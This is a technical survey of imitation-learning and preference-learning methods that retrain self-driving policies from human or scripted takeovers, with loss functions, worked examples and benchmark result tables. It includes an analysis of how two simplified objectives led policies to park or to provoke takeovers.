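Suppose B = 0 and the policy gives a score of −0.4 to drifting towards a wall. If the human then takes over, the loss for that action is 0.4, and training raises its score. If the human's manoeuvre scores 0.3 and an alternative scores 0.1, the loss is 0.2, and training moves the two scores towards the right order. An uneventful action that scores −0.2 has no loss, even if the human would have driven slightly differently. The policy therefore only has to drive well enough that the human does not take over.

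Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car that chose among 64 short preset manoeuvres. The policy had only five adjustable weights: one each for crossing a boundary, curvature, distance to the nearest obstacle and distance from a reference path, plus a constant. The team counted the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad. The table shows how many samples each method needed before the car took a right-hand corner without collisions, and how jerky the steering was after 24 rounds of training.

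| Method | Human-driven samples | All samples | Jerkiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Not achieved with 1,680 | Not achieved with 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

EIL's 311 samples amount to about a minute of human control. HG-DAgger needed even less, so EIL's advantage on the real car was smoother driving, not less human effort. HG-DAgger's training data was mostly abrupt recoveries, and its policy weaved. EIL also learned from the smooth stretches where the human did not intervene. Needing only a minute is impressive, but EIL had just five weights to learn and one corner to drive.

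In simulation, Spencer and colleagues replaced the human with a program and varied how readily it intervened. A moderate setting worked best. A program that intervened too readily prevented the policy from making mistakes it could learn from, and one that almost never intervened gave it too few corrections. In a separate racing game, the program often gave different scores to scenes that looked alike. Both EIL and HG-DAgger then learned quickly at first but stopped improving early.

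In tests on the physical car, Spencer and colleagues told the supervisor to intervene as consistently as possible, an instruction ordinary drivers don't get. If a driver tolerates a poor lane position for ten minutes, EIL will treat all ten minutes as acceptable driving.

### Takeovers that come too late

EIL can mark a longer or shorter stretch before the takeover as bad, but it doesn't estimate how late the human took over. In *Learning from Interventions Using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning*, Bi, Dhiman and colleagues (2020) included this delay in the problem formulation and used two remedies for it, separately and together.

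The simpler method, backtracking, rewrites the actions just before the takeover. It interpolates between the software's action a few steps earlier, when the driving was presumably still sound, and the human's first action. With linear interpolation, if the steering was 0 four steps before the takeover and the human steered to −0.4, the three steps in between become −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3. The policy then learns to begin the manoeuvre earlier and more gently. As with the shifted manoeuvres of Ren and colleagues, nobody checked whether a human would have driven the interpolated path.

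The other remedy divides the policy in two. An upper network predicts a sub-goal, which is a compact description of the situation the car should be in k steps later. A lower network chooses the steering and braking to get there. A late takeover changes the car's path immediately after the mistake, but a few moments later the car is probably close to where a prompt takeover would have put it. The sub-goal is therefore less sensitive to the delay than the immediate action is. The full loss is

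L = L_act(π(s, ĝ), a) + L_act(π(s, g), a) + [e^(d₊) / (e^(d₊) + e^(d₋))]²,

where ĝ is the predicted sub-goal, g is the sub-goal computed from the situation the car really reached, and a is the recorded or backtracked action. L_act measures errors in steering and braking. The last term compares d₊, the distance from ĝ to g, with d₋, the distance from ĝ to a randomly chosen situation. It is 0.25 when the two distances are equal and about 0.01 when d₊ is 1 and d₋ is 3, so training moves the prediction towards the situation that followed.

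Bi and colleagues tested this in CARLA with camera images, 80 other vehicles and a constant speed of 50 km/h, ignoring traffic lights. They began with 30 minutes of recorded driving and then let the policy drive for 15 minutes per round. The policy that combined backtracking and sub-goals drove longest and farthest between interventions. The best interval was k = 5, or 1.25 seconds. With shorter intervals the policy was merely reactive, and with longer ones the lower network could not reliably reach the sub-goal.

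In these tests, a conventional controller did most of the expert steering, and a person took over when the car was stuck in a state the controller could not recover from. Bi and colleagues also used backtracking, without sub-goals, on a one-tenth-scale truck driving among pedestrians. The amount of takeover data needed per round fell as training went on.

The most recent work on late takeovers, *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), drops the assumption that every delay is similar. Zhu, Meger and Dudek assume that the human adds up the policy's errors over a short window and intervenes when the total exceeds a threshold α, which is lower for an attentive supervisor than for a distracted one. After taking over, the human gives a rough estimate of the delay.

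These estimates make it possible to rank some stretches of driving. If a human took over at α = 5, the errors before the takeover must have exceeded 5. A stretch without a takeover at α = 3 must have had errors below 3, so it was better. If α was 8 during the stretch without a takeover, however, its errors could have been as high as 8, and the two stretches cannot be ranked. A distracted human's failure to intervene is therefore weaker evidence of good driving, which EIL does not take into account.

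The method trains a cost c(s, a) to agree with these rankings and then trains the policy with

L = c(s, π(s))² + ‖π(s) − a_h‖²,

plus a term that keeps the parameters small. The imitation term applies only where the human drove, while the cost applies everywhere, including the moments before the takeover. Zhu and colleagues report fewer crashes without a loss of performance in simulated highway, roundabout and intersection driving and in a task with a simulated humanoid. They also found that late takeovers taught the policy less than prompt ones.

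In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the human supervisor sometimes took over late without being instructed to. On several occasions the supervisor did not react in time, and on others they saw the mistake developing but waited to see whether the car would recover. Some takeovers came too late to prevent a crash. The main obstacle to using the method on the road is that it needs delay estimates, so customers would have to say after each takeover how long they had hesitated. The researchers note that drivers can give these estimates after all the driving is done, which may make this feasible for professional safety drivers.

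### Takeovers as a choice with a cost

A person may also see a small error and decide that correcting it is not worth the effort. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, built this decision into the training method. Their model gives the probability of a takeover as

P(takeover) = Φ(Q(s, a_h) − Q̄(s) − c).

Here a higher Q means a better action. Q̄(s) is the average value of the actions the human expects the robot to take, and c is the effort of intervening. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The model then averages over the actions the human might take.

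If the human's action is better than the robot's by 2 and c is 1, the probability of a takeover is Φ(1), or 84%. If c is 3, it is Φ(−1), or 16%. The robot's mistake is the same in both cases, but when intervening takes more effort, a human's failure to take over is much weaker evidence of approval. The model also assumes that the human decides without seeing the robot's next action, which fits driving because a driver usually cannot see the car's plan.

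Training combines two losses with equal weight:

J = ½ J₁ + ½ J₂.

J₁ is the error in predicting whether the human took over at each moment. J₂ is −log π(a_h | s), the usual imitation loss for moments when the human was in control. Because the takeover model is differentiable, J₁ can adjust the policy even at moments when the human did not intervene. A second network, needed only during training, learns what the human expects the robot to do.

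Korkmaz and Bıyık did not test this on driving. In one experiment, a real person supervised a robot arm that had to put a block through a matching hole. The policy had already learned from 120 human demonstrations, and it reached an 80% success rate after four rounds of three attempts each. In a separate study with ten participants aged 20 to 28, people intervened in 30–40% of the robot's operation. The model predicted when they would intervene better than a standard neural network did, and better than always predicting no intervention.

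The researchers set the cost c by hand for each task. A driver's willingness to intervene probably varies with tiredness, traffic and trust in the software, and a single value cannot reflect these changes. Korkmaz and Bıyık also acknowledge that the model considers only the current moment, so it cannot represent a human who waits to see whether the robot recovers, as Zhu and colleagues observed people doing.

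### Takeovers in place of a reward

Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO), the method of Li and colleagues, is reinforcement learning with takeovers in place of a reward function. It learns a proxy value Q(s, a), which is high for actions like the human's. The loss for the proxy value is

L_Q = (y − Q(s, â))² + I × [Q(s, a_n) − Q(s, a_h)],

where a_n is the action the policy chose, a_h is the human's action, and â is the action the car carried out. I is 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise. The second term raises the score of the human's action and lowers that of the rejected one. The first term spreads these scores backwards in time, because y is the discounted score of the policy's next action plus a bonus for trying varied actions. It contains no reward for progress or safety.

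The policy then maximises

Q(s, a) − α log π(a | s) − Q_int(s, a).

The middle term encourages exploration, and Q_int is the expected total cost of future takeovers. The cost of a takeover is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the policy's action and the human's, where each action is a vector of steering and acceleration. It is 0 if the vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. HACO applies this cost only at the first step of a takeover.

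One person with a steering wheel and pedals supervised each experiment in MetaDrive. Training with HACO took about 50 minutes and 30,000 steps, of which the human drove about 8,300. The policy then reached its destination in 83% of drives on unfamiliar roads, compared with 98% for the human. The best conventional reinforcement-learning method achieved 82%, but it needed a million steps and had about 2,770 safety violations in training, compared with 30 for HACO. A policy cloned from 36,000 steps of human driving succeeded in only 1% of drives.

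Li and colleagues also trained HACO for ten minutes in CARLA, using an overhead map of the scene as input. In an unfamiliar town, its success rate was only 35%, the same as that of a conventional method with over 60 times as much data. The comparison supports the claim that HACO needs little data, but it is weaker evidence on whether the method can produce a good driver in a more complex simulator.

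### Policies that exploit the takeover signal

Li and colleagues tried two simpler versions of HACO's objective, and both produced policies that failed every test drive.

In one experiment, every takeover had a cost of 1, regardless of what the policy had been doing, and the car learned to stay at its starting point. Suppose a moving car has a 1% chance of a takeover at each step, and training discounts future costs by 1% per step. Driving on then has an expected cost of 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, while a parked car that the human leaves alone has an expected cost of 0. Since the objective contains no reward for reaching the destination, the policy will move only if the proxy value of moving exceeds that of staying parked by more than 1.

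Late takeovers make this worse, and Li and colleagues attribute the failure to them. By the time the human reacts, the car may already be braking correctly. Suppose the policy's action is (0, −0.8), meaning no steering and firm braking, and the human's is (0.1, −0.9). A fixed cost assigns the policy's action the full penalty of 1, so training discourages the right response along with the wrong ones. The cosine cost is only 0.006, because it depends on how much the human's action differs in direction from the policy's.

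In the other version, Li and colleagues removed Q_int, so takeovers were not penalised. The car learned to drive straight towards the edge of the road. During training, this made the human take over, and the human's actions had high proxy values. The first term of L_Q passed part of this value back to the actions that had led to the takeover. The second term lowered the score of the policy's action once the human was in control, but not the scores of the actions a second earlier, so driving towards the edge still scored highly. In testing there was no human to take over, and the car left the road.

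The proxy value described how the human and the policy drove together, while the test measured the policy alone. Each of these versions ran only once, so their exact scores mean little. But both failures follow from the objectives, and a developer could easily repeat them. Counting takeovers per hour would not reveal the parked car's failure, because the count would be zero.

Even the full version of HACO drove too cautiously. Human supervisors usually slowed the car to rescue it from danger, and the policy learned to drive slowly and to yield too often at intersections. The takeovers over-represented braking, much as those in EIL's comparison with HG-DAgger over-represented abrupt steering.

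### Takeovers as preferences about the next moments

HACO applies each comparison between the human's action and the policy's only at the moment when both are known. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) also applies it to the moments that would have followed. Its program predicts where the car would go if it continued with the rejected action and shows this path to the human, who can take over before the car is in danger. Training then assumes that the human would prefer the same correction at each of the first few predicted positions s̃.

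This is a form of preference optimisation, which makes a preferred action more likely than a rejected one without fitting a separate reward. The loss is

L = −log σ(β log π(a_h | s̃) − β log π(a_n | s̃)) − log π(a_h | s),

where σ is the sigmoid function and β is 0.1. The second part is ordinary imitation of the human. If the policy considers the rejected action three times as likely as the human's, the first part is 0.75, and it falls to 0.69 when they are equally likely. One takeover thus trains the policy for several situations that the car never reached.

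Cai and colleagues compared their method with earlier ones in MetaDrive, using real human supervisors and training each interactive method for 10,000 steps. One earlier method was Proxy Value Propagation, which *From Learning to Mastery* (2025) describes as also encoding the human's intentions in a proxy value function.

| Method | Steps driven by the human | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 20,000 | 0% |
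| EIL | 6,900 | 1% |
| HACO | 6,300 | 11% |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 5,200 | 23% |
| Proxy Value Propagation | 4,900 | 46% |
| Predictive preference learning | 2,900 | 76% |
| Human driver | – | 95% |

Predictive preference learning took 12 minutes and needed the least human driving. But the ranking applies only to this small amount of training. HACO reached 83% in its original test after three times as many steps. EIL's success with five weights and one corner barely carried over to a neural network in traffic, where it reached 1%.

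To find out which parts of the method mattered, Cai and colleagues replaced the human with a trained network that took over according to a fixed rule. The full method succeeded in 81% of drives, imitation alone in 42% and the preference loss alone in 4%. The preference loss pushes the policy away from a bad action, but it needs the imitation loss to keep the policy close to good driving.

The method's performance also depends on how far ahead it applies the correction, and was best at four steps, or 0.4 seconds. Over a longer interval, the human's initial action becomes wrong for the predicted position. For example, a sharp left turn may be correct now but may put the car into the opposite lane if made half a second later. Ren and colleagues had the same problem when some of their shifted manoeuvres left the road.

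### The people and the driving tasks

Every method above assumes, to some degree, that the human's action is better than the one it replaced. *Q-OIL* (2026) tested this with eight people, all experienced in controlling robots remotely, who supervised simulated robot arms in three tasks. With a fully trained policy as the reference, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections. People tended to intervene when the robot stopped making progress, and the actions they then took were often far from ideal.

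Drivers are probably more reliable than this when they brake to avoid a collision, since driving is familiar and the right response is often obvious. Taking over because the car seems hesitant is closer to the robot-arm case. If 30–48% of such corrections were no better than the software's action, losses that always rank the human higher, such as HACO's, would often train the policy in the wrong direction. *Q-OIL* treats corrections as soft guidance for this reason.

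The driving studies have too few people to measure how much supervisors differ. HACO's results come from one person per experiment, and Spencer and colleagues trained their supervisor to be consistent. Larger studies are possible, since *InterPReT* (2026) recruited 39 people to teach a simulated race car. Most of the participants whose results it reports had little or no experience developing AI. They taught by demonstration rather than by taking over, but their results suggest how much ordinary teachers can vary. The researchers excluded one participant whose policy was slower than one that only steered left.

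Simulators also remove the danger, so people may wait longer before intervening. They may also watch more closely during a 12-minute experiment than during a daily commute. *From Learning to Mastery* notes that continuous supervision is very demanding for people, which makes it hard to use on a large scale. The people in these experiments knew that they were teaching the system, whereas a customer who takes the wheel usually wants only to get past an obstacle.

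The largest gap in this evidence comes from the policies used in the experiments. HG-DAgger's policy received seven numbers describing the road, and the MetaDrive policies received 259, most of them distances to nearby objects. These inputs came directly from the simulator or from precise positioning equipment, so there was no perception step that could misjudge a distance of 15 metres as 25. Corrections could therefore change only one learned part, which was always the right one to change. Bi and colleagues' policy did use camera images, and training adjusted some of the layers that processed those images. But the tests measured only how far the car drove between interventions, so they cannot show whether the takeovers improved the network's perception or just its steering.

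## Simulator experiments that retrain full driving models on takeovers

Four more recent studies retrain complete models that drive from camera images rather than from a ready-made description of the scene. They use post-training, which is further training of a model that can already drive, usually on a smaller, more selective dataset. All four work in simulation, and in two of them a scripted expert takes over instead of a human.

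### Takeovers by a program

*TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) began with a network whose perception follows the design of VAD. The network turns six camera views into internal features for each vehicle and map element, and two output branches share these features. The trajectory branch gives a probability to each of 4,096 preset trajectories. The control branch chooses directly among five throttle, two brake and nine steering settings, which lets it react faster than a controller following a planned path. The car averages the throttle and steering from the two branches and brakes if either branch brakes.

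The expert is PDM-Lite, a rule-based program that reads the exact state of the CARLA simulator. It runs in the background while the network drives, and takes over if it predicts a collision or if its steering differs from the network's by more than 0.2. It then drives for two seconds, and the log records both its actions and the network's. Liu and colleagues collected takeovers on routes separate from the Bench2Drive test routes, in the kinds of situation where the average driving score was below 60. They discarded the few takeovers in which the expert itself crashed, left the route or got stuck.

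Each round of post-training has two stages. In the first, the network imitates the original demonstrations and all takeovers so far, as in DAgger. The second stage uses only the newest takeovers and compares the expert's action with the network's. A round takes about 18 hours on six GPUs. The retrained network then drives again and triggers new takeovers.

### Making the rejected choice less likely

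The second stage is a form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which comes from the training of language models. Suppose that in situation x a person prefers output y_w to output y_l. An older approach first fits a reward r to many such comparisons, assuming that the person prefers y_w with probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ is the sigmoid function. It then trains the model to earn a high reward while staying close to a reference copy of itself. The best policy for that second step satisfies

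r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + c(x),

where π_ref is the reference copy and β sets how closely the policy must stay to it. The term c(x) is the same for every output, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. DPO can therefore skip the reward and train the policy directly with

L_DPO = −log σ(β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]).

Liu and colleagues use a variant called SimPO, which needs no reference copy. SimPO divides each log-probability by the length of the output, which is 1 here, and subtracts a margin γ. Their version of the loss is

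L = −log σ(β log π(y_w|x) − β log π(y_l|x) − γ) + log σ(−γ).

Here y_w is the expert's action, y_l is the action that the network currently considers most likely, and β and γ are both 0.1. If the network gives the expert's action a probability of 10% and its own choice 60%, the loss is 0.098. Training raises the probability of the expert's action and lowers that of the network's choice until the expert's action is the most likely. Then y_w and y_l are the same action, so the loss is zero and the example no longer changes the network. The final term is a constant that only shifts the minimum loss to zero.

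Liu and colleagues are only partly convincing when they argue that imitation makes the right action more likely but fails to suppress the wrong one. In the control branch, the probabilities of the steering settings add up to one, so imitation also makes the rejected setting less likely. However, it makes every other setting less likely too, including some that may be good, while the preference loss acts directly on only the two settings it compares.

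Simulation makes these pairs easy to collect because the expert and the network respond to the same situation at the same moment. Ren and colleagues used public-road logs and had to learn from unpaired preferences instead.

### Results over repeated rounds

The network improved for four rounds. The table shows its results before post-training and at its best, with the overall results first and then the success rates on three kinds of task.

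| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 61.82 | 71.39 |
| Success rate | 25.35% | 40.83% |
| Overtaking | 13.33% | 35.56% |
| Emergency braking | 36.67% | 56.67% |
| Traffic signs | 31.91% | 42.02% |
| Distance from the recorded path (open loop) | 0.87 m | 0.91 m |

The open-loop error rose slightly, so a developer relying on it would have concluded that training on the takeovers had not helped. The driving score also rose from 68.17 to 76.67 on a separate benchmark of hidden hazards, even though the model had not been trained on its scenarios.

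To see what each stage contributed, Liu and colleagues compared different versions after a single round:

| Post-training | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.82 | 25.35% |
| Imitation only, both branches | 63.64 | 29.82% |
| Preferences only, both branches | 63.44 | 33.18% |
| Both stages, trajectory branch | 64.36 | 33.18% |
| Both stages, control branch | 65.19 | 34.10% |
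| Both stages, both branches | 65.85 | 34.88% |

Some of these differences are small. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) trained each version of another CARLA model three times and found a spread of 0.3 to 0.5 points between runs on Bench2Drive. Compared with that spread, the two stages together are clearly better than either alone, but the 0.2-point difference between imitation and preferences is too small to be meaningful. The control branch's 0.83-point advantage over the trajectory branch is plausible but uncertain, because a weaker model may vary more between runs. Liu and colleagues attribute this advantage to there being few control settings, which makes them easier to tell apart, and to takeovers being short, which suits immediate control better than a longer plan.

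A hand-written rule had more effect than the first round of post-training. When the car has stood still for 2.5 seconds with no vehicle ahead, the rule applies the throttle for one second. The rule raised the original network's driving score from 56.28 to 61.82 and cut the share of routes that ran out of time from 28.76% to 14.29%, but it did not raise the success rate. The post-trained network still needs the rule, so four rounds of takeovers did not fix the inertia problem that Codevilla and colleagues described in 2019.

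### A correction that the network could not hold

The gains stopped after the fourth round, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the original network. It detects traffic lights but not whether they are red or green, and it receives only a general command such as "turn left" instead of points along the route. The inertia problem persists mainly at junctions with traffic lights.

Suppose a red light and a green light produce the same internal features, and the expert waits at red and drives on at green. If the network currently waits at both, the preference loss has no effect in the red scene, where the network already matches the expert. In the green scene, it makes waiting less likely and driving more likely. Once driving becomes the network's most likely action, the loss in the red scene starts to make waiting more likely again. With equal numbers of both scenes, training leaves the two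 actions about equally likely. The cameras record the colour, but post-training updates the two output branches, which have the same limit as a planning head above frozen perception layers.

The number of takeover samples fits this account. It fell from 8,596 in the first round to 6,106 in the second, then stayed between about 5,800 and 6,400 for the next three rounds. Unless the amount of driving per round changed, the expert was still intervening nearly as often in the fifth round as in the second.

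Liu and colleagues did not repeat the fifth round with the colour of the light added, so their explanation is untested. Other limits, such as the fixed set of trajectories, could also contribute. Still, this is the clearest known case of a driving model learning from takeovers until its structure, rather than a lack of corrections, seems to stop it from learning more.

### Words for the second before a takeover

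TakeVLA, the method in *Learning from Mistakes*, starts with a stronger model, SimLingo, which is a vision-language-action model with one front camera. SimLingo first generates a short text stating a decision and the reason for it. It then computes a path and a set of speeds from the image, the instructions and that text.

PDM-Lite again plays the human, and takes over for 2.5 seconds in any of three cases:

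- The expert would slow down behind another vehicle, but the model has not responded for 0.5 seconds.
- The car will hit something within one second if nothing changes speed or direction.
- The car is stuck in dense traffic because it has missed its chances to change lane.

The reason for the takeover also determines what the model should have written. For a predicted collision, a label about slowing to stay behind a vehicle becomes an order to stop now. The program attaches these sharper labels to the takeover and to the second before it. In that earlier second the expert has not yet acted, so the loss for one example is

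L = L_words + (1 − m) × L_action,

where m is 1 before the takeover and 0 otherwise. Setting m to 1 masks the action loss, so the model learns what to write in that second without copying the driving that led to the mistake.

The expert action is missing partly by choice, since PDM-Lite is already running in the background and could have supplied a driving action for every moment before the takeover. Leaving these actions out makes the method closer to working from a real log. But the simulator could also have been used to compare corrected words with corrected actions in the second before the takeover, and none of the reported experiments does this.

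In this stage, 20% of the samples come from the takeover data and the rest from the original training data. Higher shares of takeover data gave worse results, and training on takeover data alone gave the worst, which suggests the model was losing ordinary driving skills.

### Trial and error in replayed scenes

TakeVLA then uses reinforcement learning in reconstructions of the takeover scenes. The model generates several responses to each scene, and a simple simulation plays each one out for two seconds. The other vehicles repeat their recorded movements and do not react to the car. At each simulated step, the reward is the negative of the car's distance from the expert's trajectory, minus another 30 points if the car overlaps another vehicle. Later steps count for less.

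The training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which judges each response against the others in its group. For a response with total reward R_j, the advantage is

A_j = (R_j − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A separate penalty keeps the model close to the version that finished the imitation stage. TakeVLA uses groups of eight responses. In a smaller group of four with rewards of −4, −6, −8 and −34, where the last response causes a collision, the advantages are 0.74, 0.57, 0.41 and −1.72. The collision lowers the average reward so much that even the poor third response has a positive advantage. If all the responses earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

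After three rounds of both stages, TakeVLA had a driving score of 89.72 and a success rate of 73.73%, compared with 84.79 and 64.84% for a reproduction of SimLingo. A survey, *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), gives SimLingo a driving score of 85.94, which would reduce TakeVLA's gain from 4.93 points to 3.78. Without a rule that pushes a stationary car forward, TakeVLA scored 86.44 and SimLingo 79.19, a wider gap. Unlike TakeAD, TakeVLA collects takeovers specifically for stuck cars, which may explain why it depends less on such a rule.

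The average time to collision rose by 11.76%, from 7.23 to about 8.08 seconds. Time to collision is the distance to a road user ahead divided by the car's closing speed, and the benchmark averages it over all such road users within 100 metres. Driving more slowly would raise this average, but the benchmark's measure of speed relative to traffic hardly changed (248.79 to 249.01). An average can still hide the few dangerous moments that matter most, so the lowest value in each encounter would be a better guide to safety.

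The ablations, all after one round, show where the gains came from:

| Training added at each step | Driving score | Success rate | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SimLingo) | 84.79 | 64.84% | 7.23 s |
| Takeover data | 86.22 | 68.52% | 7.56 s |
| Sharper word labels | 86.73 | 68.04% | 7.53 s |
| Words for the second before | 87.25 | 68.35% | 7.99 s |
| Reinforcement learning | 87.79 | 68.81% | 8.16 s |

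Ordinary imitation of the takeovers accounts for nearly half of the gain in driving score and almost all of the gain in success rate. Each later step adds about half a point to the driving score, which is roughly the spread that Nguyen and colleagues found between training runs. The words for the second before the takeover make a notable difference only to time to collision, which they increase by 0.46 seconds.

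That gain disappeared when the reward measured only distance from the expert's trajectory, with no collision penalty. Time to collision fell to 7.54 seconds, so reinforcement learning had undone the benefit of the earlier words, even though the driving score stayed at 87.22.

### Whether the words cause the safer driving

SimLingo is a promising model for corrections in language because it uses the written words as input to its trajectory, and its original training paired different instructions with the driving each one calls for. TakeVLA continues this training during the imitation stage to keep the link between words and driving from weakening. For the second before a takeover, TakeVLA changed only the word labels, and the car kept a larger margin afterwards.

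But this does not prove that the words themselves make the difference, because training on them also changes features that the model uses to predict the trajectory. A direct test would give the retrained model and the original SimLingo each other's words for the same scene. If the extra margin moved with the words, they would be the cause. *Learning from Mistakes* reports no such test.

Manalu and colleagues edited the words of other models, and their results give reason to doubt that such edits reliably change the driving. Reversing the decision in ORION's reasoning moved its path no more than a harmless paraphrase did. They also removed from the camera images the object that a model had named as its reason. The three models tested stopped mentioning the object, but their new paths did not always follow their new reasoning. Similarly, when Chembu and colleagues described a changed scene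 in words, most models either overreacted or kept to their original path.

A comparison of two NVIDIA models is more encouraging for TakeVLA because it suggests that reinforcement learning, which TakeVLA also uses, may strengthen the influence of words on driving. Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 share an architecture, but only Alpamayo-1.5 had reinforcement learning after its supervised training. Replacing the stated decision with one from another scene moved the path an average of 0.07 metres more than a paraphrase did in Alpamayo-R1, and 0.48 metres more in Alpamayo-1.5. However, Alpamayo-1.5's path matched the side named in its text no more often than Alpamayo-R1's did.

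*More Than Meets the Eye?* goes further and proposes that written reasoning is a by-product of training and does not cause the plan. That is probably too strong for SimLingo, whose designers deliberately trained the connection between the two. Corrected words seem to have helped TakeVLA, but it is still unclear whether they served as instructions or as extra training in recognising danger.

### Human drivers in virtual reality

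*CoReVLA* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) used human drivers instead of a program. The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model for images and text, on about 70 gigabytes of questions and answers about driving. The model then drove in a simulator, which replayed any scene where the model crashed or came to a standstill. A driver wearing a virtual-reality headset supervised the replay and took over if it became dangerous. Each record contains the images, the model's action, the driver's action and where the driver was looking. DPO then trained the model to prefer the driver's action to its own.

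In one scene, the model accelerated on a road that looked empty and could not stop when a pedestrian stepped out from roadside plants. The human driver slowed on reaching the plants, before anyone appeared. After training, the model also slowed where it could not see the roadside, and in Bench2Drive it avoided a pedestrian who ran out from in front of a stopped car. This correction teaches a habit that depends on something visible. However, the simulator replayed only scenes in which the model had already failed, so the driver had more reason to expect trouble than a commuter would.

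On a ten-route subset of Bench2Drive, the driving score rose from 53.26 to 72.18 and the success rate from 20% to 50%, or from two completed routes to five. Fang and colleagues also report a lead of 7.96 points over the best earlier method, but that method's score comes from the full benchmark of 220 routes. The before-and-after comparison is fairer, and the improvement it shows is believable, but ten routes are too few to establish its size.

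### A small network beside a large one

A correction does not have to change the large model at all. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Human Driving*, trained a small second network on human interventions and blended its output with that of an existing model. People watched the car drive in CARLA and corrected it from a keyboard. The second network has its own camera input and learns both the human's action and the probability P that a takeover is necessary. The car then carries out

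action = P × (second network's action) + (1 − P) × (large model's action).

In one recorded scene, the large model's steering was −0.16 and the human's was −0.34. If the second network reproduces the human's steering and P is 0.8, the car steers at −0.30. Blending works well for adjustments like this one. It is riskier when the two networks steer opposite ways round an obstacle, because at P = 0.5 the car would steer between the two paths, towards the obstacle. Imitation can also produce this averaging error.

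The driving score of LMDrive, a driving model built on a language model, rose from 26.96 to 35.61 on long routes. Shi and colleagues report fewer traffic violations, but this holds only for the shorter routes. On the long routes, the factor that penalises violations worsened from 0.724 to 0.650, and the score rose because the car completed more of the route (54.8% instead of 46.9%). The penalty factor worsened partly because a car that gets further has more chances to break a rule.

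The method also needs enough interventions. With up to 1,500 frames of human driving, the combined system scored 26.45, slightly below LMDrive alone, and Shi and colleagues suspect that the network misjudged when to take over. A version trained once on a fixed dataset, without repeated rounds of collection, scored 12.66, less than half of what LMDrive scored alone. The drivers' experience mattered much less. The system scored 34.50 with interventions by inexperienced drivers and 35.61 with interventions by experienced ones. Most of the errors were obvious departures from the route, which almost anyone could correct.

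Shi and colleagues call their method online learning, but the training in their experiments took 12 hours. The car improves between rounds of driving, not during the drive in which the person intervenes.

### What each method can change

CoReVLA and TakeVLA train their language models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights W fixed and adds a small correction, the product of two matrices B and A. If W is 1,000 by 1,000 and B and A have an inner dimension of 8, training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. This saves memory and limits how far a few takeovers can change the model.

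| Method | Who takes over | What the takeovers train |
|---|---|---|
| TakeAD | Program | The trajectory and control branches |
| TakeVLA, imitation | Program | The language model through LoRA, and other parts of the network |
| TakeVLA, reinforcement learning | Program | The language model only, through LoRA |
| CoReVLA | Human in virtual reality | The language model and the layers that pass it image features, through LoRA |
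| Online behaviour cloning | Human with a keyboard | A separate small network, including its image layers |

In the earlier example, a car brakes late because its perception puts a vehicle at 25 metres when the true distance is 15. TakeAD's output branches can learn to brake earlier when a vehicle appears to be 25 metres away, but they cannot correct the distance estimate. CoReVLA can make better use of what its image encoder extracts, but it does not retrain the encoder. TakeVLA's imitation stage can change more of the model than the other two methods can, although TakeVLA does not measure whether this stage improved perception.

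Shi and colleagues' small network avoids the problem by processing the images itself. They report that it can recognise the colour of traffic lights, and that in one test it kept braking at a red light that LMDrive would have run. A second network with its own cameras could provide the information that TakeAD's branches lack. However, the large model keeps its fault, so the car depends on the small network to detect every situation in which the fault matters.

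### What the scripted expert knows

PDM-Lite makes the TakeAD and TakeVLA experiments easy to repeat, but it has the true state of the scene and takes over as soon as a preset condition holds. Even the half-second wait in TakeVLA is a fixed rule, so neither study tests what happens when a person notices the danger late, as real drivers often do.

The expert's extra knowledge can also make its corrections harder to learn. If the expert brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, the model may learn to brake for vans. If the expert takes a narrow gap because it knows the exact speed of an oncoming car, the model may copy the maneuver without knowing the speed. According to *Learning from Mistakes*, this difference in knowledge is why TakeVLA's time to collision stopped improving after the first round.

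Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect on ordinary demonstrations from the same expert. They changed PDM-Lite to ignore road users outside the camera's view, brake near visible hazards without relying on exact speeds, and slow down at night and in heavy rain. The modified expert drove no better than the original. But training the same network on the modified expert's demonstrations, with the same amount of data, raised its score from 22.51 to 34.05 on a benchmark of long routes and from 83.56 to 84.94 on Bench2Drive.

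They then changed how the network receives its route. The old design added the next target point in a small final layer, where it could override the visual information, and the car sometimes steered towards the point through other traffic. Removing that layer and feeding the point in earlier, alongside the image features, raised the Bench2Drive score to 87.26. Adding the previous and following target points raised it to 89.29, within 0.5 of TakeVLA's score. The final model, trained on more varied data but no takeovers, reached 95.

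## Training on simulated outcomes instead of human corrections

TakeAD and TakeVLA both rely on an expert to show what the car should have done. A rival approach lets the policy drive in simulation and learn from its crashes. Human takeovers would then serve at most to find hard scenes, like the ones TakeVLA replayed. This is attractive because a person shows only one response, often late, while a policy can try thousands in simulation, each starting before the mistake.

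In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, an early large test from Waymo, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of urban driving, combining imitation with reinforcement learning on simple rewards. They grouped the test scenarios by how likely a collision was. Imitation alone did well in easy scenarios that the recordings covered. The combination had over 38% fewer failures than imitation alone in the hardest scenarios.

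### The training loop

The usual loop has four steps:

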